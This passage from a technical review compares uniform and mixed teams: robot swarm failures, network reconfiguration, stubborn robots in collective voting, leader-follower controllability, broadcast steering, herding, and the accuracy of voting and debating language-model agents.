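| Failure in a swarm of ten | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors and working sensors | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors and working sensors | 1,279 s |

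Robots that failed completely made little difference, but a single robot with failed motors more than doubled the time the swarm took to reach the beacon. With two such robots, the swarm reached it in only six of the ten runs, and even in those six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

To estimate what would happen in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a "k-out-of-N" model, in which a swarm of N robots works as long as at least k of them do. If robots fail at random and run for an average time T before failing, each is still working at time t with probability p = e^(−t/T). The reliability of the swarm is the probability that k or more robots are still working:

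R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to N.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. The value T = 8 hours comes from a two-year study of 13 robots. With N = 10 and k = 5, reliability is about 0.995 after 100 minutes and 0.84 after four hours.

Adding robots helps in this version of the model, but it ignores the delays that broken robots cause, which get longer as the swarm grows. The diameter of a swarm of N robots is proportional to √N, so a bigger swarm has further to go to get clear of a broken robot. Its speed is proportional to 1/√N, so it also moves more slowly. The time to get clear is distance divided by speed, so it is proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm.

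The researchers then asked whether too many other robots would fail in that time. Since the swarm always freed itself from one motor failure in ten but often not from two, they assumed that it could cope with failures in up to 10 per cent of its robots. Putting their figures into the formula gives these results:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can cope with | Reliability |
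|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 117 min | 17.3 | 8 | below 0.01 |

Doubling the size of a swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate, but the expected number of failures rises almost fourfold, because there are twice as many robots and each has twice as long to fail. More reliable robots raise the limit on swarm size but don't remove it. If robots run for an average of 24 hours before failing, instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from about 20 robots to about 70.

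The exact figures are not very reliable. They are extrapolated from ten robots to as many as a hundred, and calculated as if every failure were the worst kind, although dead batteries and other complete failures did little harm in the experiments. The model also applies only to tasks that need robots to stay together. In foraging, where each robot can work alone, a robot with failed motors doesn't hold the others back unless it blocks the way. Still, as Bjerknes and Winfield point out, one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that swarms are robust simply because they are large.

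The experiments do not favour mixed teams either. A rule that made healthy robots stay close to a broken one caused the problem, and a mixed swarm with the same rule would have it too.

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that robots need to detect broken teammates and isolate them, much as an immune system deals with rogue cells. They cite a method, inspired by fireflies that flash in unison, for detecting failed robots so that working ones can drag them away. Partially failed robots are harder to detect. O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, argued that swarms also need to diagnose the fault, a step that earlier methods had left out. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that dealing with gradual faults before they hindered the swarm worked as well as or better than reacting to them in almost all the cases tested.

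### Borrowing a neighbour's sensor

A robot that has lost one component may be able to use a teammate's. Ramachandran, Preiss and Sukhatme (2019, *Resilience by Reconfiguration*) developed a method for mixed teams that share sensors and computers over a wireless network. In their example, small drones carry cameras and rely on larger drones to process the images. If a processor on a large drone fails, a central controller changes which drones communicate with each other, so that each can again reach a working processor.

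The controller keeps a table, Γ, with a row for each robot and a column for each resource. An entry is 1 if the robot has that resource and 0 if not. A second table, Ā, has a 1 wherever two robots are in direct contact, and counts each robot as in contact with itself. The product ĀΓ gives the number of working copies of each resource that each robot can reach directly.

Suppose four drones are linked in a ring in numerical order, and drones 2 and 3 carry processors. Those two can each reach two processors, their own and each other's, while drones 1 and 4 can each reach only the one on a neighbouring drone. If the processor on drone 2 fails, drone 1 has nowhere to send its images, while the other three drones can each reach one processor. A new link between drones 1 and 3 restores drone 1's access, so every drone can reach one processor.

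In a team of n robots, the best possible case is for every robot to have every resource and to be in contact with all the others, which makes every entry of ĀΓ equal to n. The researchers measure how far a team falls short of this by

‖nJ − ĀΓ‖∗

where J is a table of ones and the bars stand for the nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. After a failure, the controller looks for a network that reduces this number without cutting any robot off or changing more than a set number of links. It then works out where the robots should go, since they have to be close enough to communicate but not so close that they collide. The whole calculation takes a few seconds, and the researchers tested the method on seven real drones.

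The method does not cover the loss of a whole robot, because the damaged drone must still be able to fly, communicate and determine its position. If the team no longer has a resource that the task requires, the controller sends all the robots home, so a lone specialist is as much of a weak point as before.

Ramachandran, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2020) later studied robots that track moving targets, in *Resilient Monitoring in Heterogeneous Multi-robot Systems through Network Reconfiguration*. In their approach, the substitute for a failed sensor does not have to be the same kind of sensor. This is called diverse redundancy, and it is possible only in a team with different sensors. Each robot and its immediate neighbours must have enough information between them to work out the targets' positions. If a high-flying robot loses its high-resolution camera, for example, a lower-flying neighbour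 with a cheaper camera might be able to provide the missing information.

Reconfiguration therefore gives a mixed team some of the interchangeability that a uniform team has from the start, as long as the network and the controller keep working.

### Robots that never change their minds

Robots can also hold back a group's decisions. The stubborn robots that Antonic and colleagues studied are a little like robots with failed motors, because their neighbours keep treating both as normal members.

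Antonic and colleagues considered two kinds of attack. In one, all the stubborn robots back the worse of two options. In the other, a few back the better option while the rest back the worse one, which can keep the swarm from deciding. The number of robots stubbornly backing the worse option ranged from none to half the number of ordinary robots. The swarm reached a decision when 70 per cent of the ordinary robots agreed. Its loss was zero if it chose the better option, the difference in quality between the two options if it chose the worse one, and the maximum of 1 if it stayed undecided.

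The ordinary robots used either the voter rule, which reads one neighbour's opinion at a time, or the majority rule, which in the main analysis reads eight. If a share k of the robots use the voter rule, each robot reads on average

k + 8(1 − k)

opinions per time step. A swarm that uses only the majority rule reads eight. When robots switched directly to the opinion they had picked, up to 20 per cent of them could use the voter rule without increasing the average loss from attacks that all backed the worse option. For attacks meant to prevent a decision, the limit was 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, the average falls to 0.2 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.6 opinions per step, a saving of about a sixth.

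The mixed swarms were therefore only as robust as the best uniform swarm, but at a lower cost. Under a more cautious rule, in which a robot that hears a conflicting opinion first becomes undecided, they did not match it, and only the swarm in which every robot used the majority rule had the lowest loss.

The case for mixing is stronger for swarms of very simple robots. Each extra opinion read reduced the swarm's loss two to four times as much when most robots used the voter rule as when majority-rule robots were common. If it is impractical for every robot to read eight opinions, a designer can therefore get much of the benefit by having a minority do so. These results come from equations for a very large swarm in which any robot can hear from any other. In a real swarm, robots mostly hear from those nearby, so a cluster of stubborn robots could dominate its own neighbourhood, and the positions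 of the majority-rule robots would matter.

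## Steering a group from outside: does uniformity make control easier?

The claim that teams of identical agents are easier to control can mean that people can direct them more easily, or that they are more controllable in the mathematical sense, where an outside input can bring the group to any chosen state. Uniformity often makes mathematical control harder, because an input that affects every agent in the same way cannot move them apart.

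### Two followers and one leader

Suppose two robots on a line follow a leader, and an operator controls only the leader's position, u. Each follower moves towards the leader at a speed proportional to the distance between them:

dx₁/dt = a₁(u − x₁)

dx₂/dt = a₂(u − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the followers' positions, and a₁ and a₂ are positive numbers that set how strongly each responds. If both rates equal a, subtracting one equation from the other gives

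d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −a(x₁ − x₂)

The leader's position cancels out of the equation for the gap between the two robots, so the gap shrinks at the same rate whatever the leader does. The operator can gather the robots in one place but cannot choose the distance between them.

Control theorists have a standard test for such systems. They write the equations as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where B gives the input's direct effect on each robot and A describes how the robots' positions affect their own motion. In this example B = (a₁, a₂) and AB = (−a₁², −a₂²). If these two lists point in different directions, the operator can combine their effects to reach any state. They do so when the determinant of the matrix with B and AB as its columns is not zero:

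a₁(−a₂²) − a₂(−a₁²) = a₁a₂(a₁ − a₂)

This is zero only when the rates are equal.

Suppose a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1 per second, both robots start at 0, and the operator wants robot 1 at 1 metre and robot 2 back at 0. The operator can do this by first holding the leader at −5.33 metres for 0.69 seconds, which brings robot 1 to −4 metres and robot 2 to −2.67 metres. Holding the leader at 2.67 metres for another 0.69 seconds then brings robot 1 to 1 metre and robot 2 to 0.

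The robots can only pass through that state, though, because holding them there would require the leader to be at 1 for robot 1 and at 0 for robot 2 at the same time. Small differences also give only weak control. If a₁ were 1.01 instead of 2, the same timing would require sending the leader about 575 metres one way and 288 metres the other to open the same one-metre gap.

### Symmetry around a leader

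Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009), in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, studied larger groups in which followers also respond to each other. Every follower uses the same rule to move towards its neighbours in a fixed communication network. Its velocity is the sum of the differences between their positions and its own. The leader instead goes wherever the operator sends it.

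They proved that the group is uncontrollable if some followers could trade places without changing the equations. In symbols, JA = AJ for some rearrangement J that moves at least one follower. The pair with equal rates is the simplest case. A ring of robots with one leader is also never controllable, because each robot on the leader's left has a counterpart on its right.

But the followers do not have to be different kinds of robot. Take three identical robots in a line. If the middle one leads, the other two are mirror images and the operator cannot separate them at will. If an end robot leads, the near follower responds to the leader and to the far follower, while the far follower responds only to the near one:

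dx₁/dt = (u − x₁) + (x₂ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

Now B = (1, 0) and AB = (−2, 1), so the determinant of [B AB] is 1 and the group is controllable. Rahmani and colleagues note that a line of any length is controllable when the leader is at one end. The operator needs asymmetry, which a homogeneous team can get from which agents communicate with each other.

Asymmetry does not always make a group controllable. In one example, the followers' links to each other have no symmetry at all, but the leader connects to every follower. The group is still uncontrollable because the leader pulls equally on all of them, so it can move the group but not choose its shape. In the worst case, every robot connects to every other, and the operator has to control all but one of them. Cutting some of the links can make such a group controllable from a single leader.

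For many tasks, the network's symmetry doesn't matter. A leader that stands still eventually draws all the followers in a connected network to its own position, even if the network is symmetric. An operator needs differences between the robots to arrange them in a particular formation, but not to gather them.

### One signal for many robots

The problem is acute for very small robots. Chemists have built "nanocars", single molecules with wheels and light-driven motors, and a batch the size of an aspirin tablet contained about 4 × 10¹⁹ of them. Nobody can send each one its own instructions. The website Robohub suggests reproducing this situation with several radio-controlled cars tuned to one frequency.

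*Controlling Many Differential-Drive Robots with Uniform Control Inputs* (Becker, Onyuksel and colleagues, 2014) shows how to steer wheeled robots that all receive the same broadcast commands to turn and drive. If the robots are identical, each one's path is a shifted and rotated copy of every other's. If they turn at different rates, the same commands send them in different directions. For example, a command to turn 90 degrees turns a robot with a turning factor of 0.5 by 45 degrees and one with a factor of 1.5 by 135 degrees, and the next command to drive forward separates them.

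In their model, move k changes the position of robot i by

vᵢ u(k) cos(θᵢ + εᵢkφ) in the x direction and vᵢ u(k) sin(θᵢ + εᵢkφ) in the y direction.

Here φ is the turn commanded before each move, u(k) is the distance commanded, θᵢ is the robot's starting direction, and εᵢ and vᵢ are its turning and driving factors. With the turns fixed in advance, the final positions depend linearly on the distances, so the operator solves 2n linear equations to send n robots to chosen places. In principle 2n moves are enough, but they tend to involve very long drives. About 4n moves give the shortest paths.

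The method does not make the group fully controllable. Each of the n robots has two coordinates and a heading, so the group has 3n quantities to set, but the method controls only 2n + 1. The operator can choose every robot's position and the total commanded turn, but that one turn determines all the final headings.

To plan the whole sequence beforehand, the operator also needs to know each robot's turning factor, driving factor, starting position and heading. Becker and colleagues tested this with three robots programmed to turn at different rates. Over ten runs, the robots ended up an average of 4.4 centimetres from where they should have been. Errors would accumulate over longer paths because nothing corrects them.

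A second method uses feedback and can do without the turning factors. A camera system tracks every robot's position and heading while the robots keep turning, and a computer sets the driving command to

u = −(1/n) Σ (xᵢ cos θᵢ + yᵢ sin θᵢ), summed over all the robots,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are measured from robot i's own goal. A robot's term is positive if driving forward would take it away from its goal. All the robots therefore drive forward when that brings them closer to their goals on balance, and backward when it does not. If neither helps, they turn until one does. Becker and colleagues proved that in the absence of noise this brings every robot to its goal, provided that no two turn at the same rate.

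A test of the method used four robots with wheels between 102 and 152 millimetres in diameter. Even when the computer incorrectly treated all the wheels as the same size, the robots' total squared distance from their goals fell from 4.27 to 0.01 square metres. The robots reach their goals faster when the computer uses the correct wheel-size factors, which it can learn by measuring how far each robot moves.

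The method also worked on robots with nearly identical wheels, because real robots slip and turn imprecisely. In simulations of 120 identical robots, intermediate movement errors gave the best results. With very small errors, the robots took extremely long to reach their goals, and with large ones they moved further away. In one practice run the real robots converged unusually fast, which the researchers traced to a badly placed antenna that made some robots miss commands to turn. Identical robots can therefore get the differences they need by chance, just as Kaminka and Douchan's identical foragers avoided blocking each other by choosing their manoeuvres at random.

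Using differences in this way takes many messages. The feedback method needs about 20n to position n robots, compared with 2n if the operator can address each robot separately, and Becker and colleagues consider it best suited to tens of robots. A designer who can send separate commands does not need to make the robots different for this purpose.

### Herding a mixed flock

A shepherd also steers a group from outside, by making its members move away or follow. The herding experiments described earlier compared teams of similar shepherds with teams of different ones, while other researchers have varied the sheep.

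*Demonstrating the Differential Impact of Flock Heterogeneity on Multi-agent Herding* (Bennett, Bullock and Lawry, 2021) reports simulations in which a team of simple herders had to move a flock to a target. A flock was more heterogeneous when it was divided into more social groups. Adding groups made the herders perform worse when sheep were attracted to members of their own group, but could make the herders perform better when sheep were attracted to members of other groups. This is probably because attraction within groups splits the flock into clusters that the herders have to move separately, while attraction between groups pulls the flock together. The number of groups alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a flock is to steer.

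Differences in how sheep respond to the shepherd are more disruptive. In *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem*, Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud (2026) simulated flocks of 46 agents in which each agent either ran from the shepherd or followed it. Herding alone delivered the whole flock only when every agent ran away, because even a few followers kept the shepherd from getting into position behind the flock. Leading alone did so only when every agent followed.

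A simple combination of leading and herding worked for every mixture tested. The shepherd checks whether the nearest agent is approaching. If it is, the shepherd leads the followers to the target. Otherwise, the shepherd herds. It needs to know where all the agents are, but not which are followers or how many there are. It still delivered the whole flock within the time limit when each agent had up to about a 1 per cent chance of changing type at every time step.

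Other methods require more information. Fujioka, Ogura and Wakamiya (2023), in *Shepherding Heterogeneous Flocks*, describe one in which the shepherd has to know which sheep ignore it. These unresponsive sheep still stay close to other sheep, so the shepherd first drives the responsive sheep to them, then moves the responsive sheep to the goal, and the others go with them. In simulated flocks of 10, 30 and 50 sheep, this method succeeded more often than chasing whichever sheep was furthest from the goal.

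In another of their methods, the shepherd predicts where a normal sheep would go, labels any sheep that strays too far from the prediction as a variant, and guides only the rest. A normal sheep keeps some distance from other sheep but stays near them, matches their direction and avoids the shepherd. A variant lacks one to three of these four responses, which gives 14 possible kinds. The method succeeded in more than 60 per cent of simulations for every kind. But each flock contained only one kind of variant, and Fujioka and colleagues warn that the test for spotting variants may fail when there are several. A second shepherd could also make the predictions wrong by moving the sheep unexpectedly.

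In *Optimal flock formation induced by agent heterogeneity*, Montanari, Barioni and colleagues (2025) report that flocks with optimally chosen differences between agents got into formation 20 to 40 per cent faster than flocks of identical agents. *Agree to Disagree* (2026) warns that unplanned differences can destabilise a flock or make it collapse. A designer who inherits a flock's differences, rather than choosing them, has to measure them to know what they are.

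### Describing and checking a team

Uniform teams have a clearer advantage when people have to predict what a team will do. Joshi and colleagues give each agent in a swarm its own equation of motion,

dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ),

where xᵢ is the agent's state, uᵢ its control input and wᵢ outside disturbances such as wind. In a uniform swarm every fᵢ is the same function, so an engineer can work it out once and use it for a thousand robots. A mixed swarm needs a function for each type. The engineer also has to check how the types affect one another. One type can meet only its own kind, but three types can meet in six combinations and ten types in 55.

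These numbers can overstate the extra work. Strömbom's equations for followers and evaders differ by only one sign, and Becker's robots differ only in their turning and driving factors. A drone and a ground vehicle, however, would need quite different equations. A uniform team can also become mixed without warning. In the swarm experiments by Bjerknes and Winfield, a robot whose motors failed no longer followed the equation that described the others.

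Having one equation also does not make a team's behaviour easy to predict. Wareham (2022), in *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks*, analysed how much computing it takes to check and design teams of robots that move in steps on a grid, sense nearby squares without error, and choose their moves by fixed rules. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm always solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 50, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 125,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁵.

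| Problem | One type of robot | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given team will complete its task | Intractable | Intractable |
| Build the robots' controllers from a library of rules | Intractable | Intractable |
| Choose ready-made controllers from a library | Tractable | Intractable |

Unlike the checking problem, the two design problems limit how long the team may take. The intractability results rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe, such as P ≠ NP. They hold even for robots that have no memory and do not alter their surroundings. Wareham also shows that several kinds of approximate method, including algorithms that are correct with high probability, cannot solve these problems reliably in general.

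Uniformity therefore helps with only one of the three problems. If a library has 100 controllers and all 20 robots must use the same one, the designer can simulate 100 teams and keep one that works. With exactly two types, there are 4,950 pairs of controllers and over a million ways to assign each pair to 20 starting places, or about 5.2 billion teams. A large number of candidates does not prove that a problem is intractable, since an algorithm can sometimes avoid trying them all, but Wareham's proof rules out such an algorithm for the general case.

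These results show that no efficient method works for every team and environment, but many real cases may be easy. When there is a deadline, an engineer can check one of Wareham's teams by simulating it until then, and this works equally well for uniform and mixed teams. However, each simulation covers only one environment and one starting arrangement, and Wareham's model leaves out the sensing errors and unpredictable delays of real robots.

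### People at the controls

Controllability in the mathematical sense means only that a suitable signal exists, so a controllable group can still be very hard for a person to direct. In the two-follower example, the operator had to send the leader more than five metres the wrong way to move one robot a metre forward. A computer can calculate that signal, but a person with a joystick would be unlikely to find it. *Interacting with networks* (Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues, 2012) connects a network's layout to its controllability from a single leader, partly to make such networks easier for people to interact with.

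*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* examines how a person can influence a robot collective through a few special members. It found that a person can do this without changing the collective's structure, but needs more than one leader and risks splitting the group. "Stakeholders", which influence other robots and are influenced by them, could sustain their influence over some kinds of collective better than groups of leaders could. Adding leaders or stakeholders to a group of identical robots makes it behaviourally mixed, so a few different members may make an otherwise uniform group easier to direct.

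Direct comparisons of people directing uniform and mixed teams seem scarce. One person supervised CERBERUS's mixed team, but nobody tested that supervisor with a uniform team in the same caves. A useful experiment would have many operators direct both kinds of team in the same caves, and would record their mistakes, how quickly they noticed a faulty robot, and whether they finished the task. It should also vary the amount of automation, because software that assigns each job to a suitable robot could spare the operator much of the extra work of a mixed team.

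## Language models that vote and debate: two mixed agents against sixteen identical ones

Teams of language-model agents often have a simpler job than teams of robots, because every agent gets the same question and the team has to combine their answers into one. In a vote, the agents answer separately and the most common answer wins. In a debate, they read one another's answers and can revise their own over several rounds. Even copies of one model can disagree, because a model generates its words partly at random.

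Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested whether adding copies of a model helps more than mixing different models. They built teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents from three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They tested the teams on seven benchmarks (standard tests) covering arithmetic, science, formal logic, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions.

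The study compared four levels of diversity. Agents either shared a model or used different ones, and either had the same instructions or each had a persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. Agents that share a model but have different personas count as a mixed team here, because their instructions change how they respond. The table shows the smallest team of each kind that matched sixteen identical agents when the agents voted.

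| Team | Agents needed | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Debate gave much the same result, with two fully mixed agents scoring 67.9 per cent and sixteen identical ones 65.5 per cent. It took four times as many model calls, because each debate lasted four rounds.

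The eightfold difference in team size exaggerates the benefit of mixing, because uniform teams stopped improving at about four agents. A team that beats four identical agents will probably beat sixteen or more. The last column is a better measure of the benefit, and it shows the best fully mixed team 11 points above the best uniform one. These totals are approximate, however. In the paper's separate results for each benchmark, two fully mixed agents average 72.5 per cent, not 67.7.

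### Why more copies stop helping

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. A majority vote is right with probability 0.648 among three copies and 0.787 among fifteen. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, these probabilities fall to 0.352 and 0.213. A large uniform team therefore gives whatever answer its model gives most often, and adding more copies does not change that answer.

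When copies of the same model vote on a hard question, the answer they choose is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science questions and found that voting among copies hurt on 56.6 per cent of the questions for one model and 65.7 per cent for the other.

Yang and colleagues explain the plateau with information theory. Let X be the question, Y the right answer, and Z₁, …, Zₙ the agents' outputs. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question. For four equally likely options, it is 2 bits. The information that the outputs provide about the answer is the sum of what each one adds to those before it, and it cannot exceed that uncertainty:

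I(Z₁, …, Zₙ; Y | X) = Σ I(Zᵢ; Y | X, Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁) ≤ H(Y|X)

The ceiling is the same for uniform and mixed teams, but they may approach it at different speeds. Yang and colleagues define an effective channel as an independent source of relevant information. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way provide about one channel between them. In their model, the answer depends on separate pieces of evidence, and each channel has a probability α of revealing any given piece. After K channels, the expected share of the uncertainty that remains is at most

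(1 − α)ᴷ

With α = 0.3, that is 70 per cent after one channel, 49 per cent after two and 24 per cent after four. The early channels help most, as they do in the results.

The theory does not prove that mixed teams do better. Only an experiment can determine how many channels a set of copies provides. The theory also gives only a minimum for each team's information, and the team with the higher minimum may not have more information in practice. A vote also does not use all the information in the answers. If one agent is always right and two others always agree on a wrong answer, someone who knows this can pick the right answer every time, but the majority is always wrong.

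### Counting effective channels

Nobody can count the true channels without knowing the right answers, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from the agents' text. A separate program turns each agent's written reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow of length 1. Texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Put these cosines for all n agents in a table G, divide every entry by n, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. The effective channel count is then

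K* = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ

If two agents give identical answers, every entry of the divided table is 0.5. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so H = 0 and K* = 1. If their answers are at right angles, the table has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so H = 1 and K* = 2. For two answers with a cosine of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and K* is about 1.22.

This is Balch's social entropy with eigenvalues in place of group shares. If a team splits into groups whose members write identical answers, and different groups' answers are at right angles, the eigenvalues equal the group shares. A team with three agents of one kind and one of another then has K* = 2^0.811 ≈ 1.75.

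K* is a rough guide to accuracy. These are the figures for voting on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Team | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Giving agents personas raised K* about three times as much as using different models did, but it improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. A persona probably changes how an agent writes more than which mistakes it makes.

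Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures differences in meaning, which may be irrelevant to the task. It also depends on the embedding program; its correlation with accuracy was 0.40 with one program and 0.23 with another. It predicts accuracy better on reasoning tasks than on factual ones. Diversity among the correct answers alone predicted accuracy much better than K* did, but partly because a team with more correct agents has more correct answers to differ from one another. A designer can calculate this diversity only after learning which answers are right. The theory also rests on idealised assumptions, such as independent pieces of evidence.

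Even mixed teams may contain few independent opinions. If every pair of agents has correlation c, averaging n of them reduces random error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent agents. This effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/c as n grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applied a similar measure to debates among 3 to 30 agents. On hard general-knowledge questions, mixing three model families lowered c from 0.85 to 0.54, which raised the ceiling from 1.18 effective agents to 1.86. On hard arithmetic, mixing raised the ceiling from 1.74 to 2.85, so by this measure even 30 mixed agents are worth fewer than three independent ones.

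### How good was the best single model?

A vote between two agents cannot correct errors in the usual way, because every disagreement is a tie. Suppose the agents are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the team breaks ties at random. Its accuracy is the chance that both are right plus half the chance that exactly one is, which works out at

(p₁ + p₂)/2

So the pair does exactly as well as its average member, or, if the team always sides with the same agent, as well as that agent. The success of two mixed agents by vote must therefore come from better individual agents or from a way of breaking ties that uses more than the votes, since neither agent can outvote the other's mistakes. A pair also includes only two of the three models, while the uniform baseline averages all three, so leaving out the weakest would raise the pair's score.

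That average is the main weakness of the comparison. If three uniform teams, each built from a different model, scored 75, 65 and 55 per cent, a mixed team that scored 68 would beat their average of 65, but a designer who knew the scores would use the first model alone.

On the formal logic test, Yang and colleagues did compare the mixture with the best single model, and the mixture won by 5 to 14 points for teams of four or more. They used debate scores, though, and debating made some uniform teams much worse. Four Llama agents with personas scored 54.0 per cent by vote and 24.6 per cent after a debate. A designer who had only Llama would simply hold a vote. The paper's voting results give a closer contest:

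| Agents, all with personas | Best single model, by vote | Three models mixed, by vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 54.0% |

The test has 126 questions, so the mixture's best score is only four questions ahead of the best single-model score. Four Llama agents with personas did as well as sixteen agents that differed in both model and persona. Mixing models helped more consistently without personas, when mixed teams of four or more beat the best single model by 4.0 to 5.6 points.

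Yang and colleagues also tried two commercial models on this test. With voting, personas raised the score of two-agent GPT-5-mini teams from 0 to 35.7 per cent. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model was failing to give its answers in a form that the marking program could read, and that the personas somehow fixed this, so the gain may not be evidence that diversity helps.

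### Repeated samples from one strong model

The strongest support for the best-single-model objection comes from research on Mixture-of-Agents, a different way of combining answers. Several "proposer" models each write an answer, and an "aggregator" model blends them into a new one. The original paper, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), reported that several different proposers consistently beat repeated samples from one model.

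Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, got the opposite result. They used the same six open models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares a system's answers with reference answers. Individually, the models won between 25.4 and 53.1 per cent of comparisons. A mixture of all six won 59.1 per cent, but six samples from the best model, a method they call Self-MoA, won 65.7 per cent. Both teams used the same aggregator and the same number of proposals, so the difference came from the choice of proposers. Li, Lin and colleagues suspect that the original study repeatedly sampled a weaker model, although the original paper does not name the model.

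Li and colleagues then tried three specialised models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. Six samples from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures on every subject, but a designer may not know what kind of question is coming and so which specialist to use. When they combined the three subjects and used only the code model, which had the best average, it scored 59.69 per cent. Two of the 13 mixtures scored higher, with 59.86 and 60.04 per cent.

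Diversity helped when the proposers' quality stayed the same. Across more than 70 combinations of models and randomness settings, both quality and diversity predicted the result, but quality had the larger effect on all three subjects. Adding a second model usually raises diversity and lowers average quality, so whether it helps depends on how much weaker the second model is. When Li and colleagues added a model of equal strength to 30 samples from another, accuracy rose by around 2 per cent, but it fell by more than 1.5 per cent when they added a weaker one.

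The two studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. Yang and colleagues mixed models of roughly similar size and compared them with an average, while Li and colleagues mixed models of very different quality and compared them with the best.

### Tests with stronger models

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, suggest that whether mixing models helps depends on the method of combining their answers. They compared a mixed team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a uniform team of three Claude Opus agents on 42 tasks, from debugging to ethics. They scored each team by how often judges preferred its answer to that of a single Claude Opus call, so 0.5 means no improvement. The scores in the third column come from judges that had no part in choosing the team's answer.

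| Team and method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, judges pick the best answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Uniform, judges pick the best answer | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Mixed, agents vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed, a model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

They explain the pattern with a simple model. Let M be the average quality of a mixed team's answers and O the expected quality of its best one. The selector's skill, s, is 0 if it picks at random and 1 if it always finds the best. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

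sO + (1 − s)M

Copies of the strongest model all produce answers of about the same quality, B, so choosing among them gains nothing. The mixed team wins when the selector's skill, s, is greater than (B − M)/(O − M). If B is 70, M is 64 and O is 76, s must be above 0.5.

Blending does not select an answer, so on this account it should favour a uniform team, as Li and colleagues found. Maryanskyy and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and some evidence is against it. The original Mixture-of-Agents paper found that blending beat having a model pick one answer. Self-MoA also gained from repeated samples of one model, which should be worthless on this account. The original judges were also scoring answers they had chosen themselves. With independent judges, the mixed team's lead over a single call shrank from 31 points to 11.

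Forecasting allows another way of combining answers, because agents give probabilities, which a team can average. An old identity shows what this achieves. If the outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the average forecast is p̄, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

When a team averages its members' forecasts, its squared error is their average squared error minus their diversity. Suppose two agents assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, and the diversity term is 0.01, so the team's error is 0.09. Averaging forecasts always does at least as well as the average member. But the second agent's error alone is only 0.04, so the best-single-model objection applies here too.

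Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used this approach on 113 questions about world events. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model trained specially for forecasting. The best team had two forecasts from the special model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Replacing Grok lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, even though Grok was only the third best model on its own. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two models made such similar forecasts.

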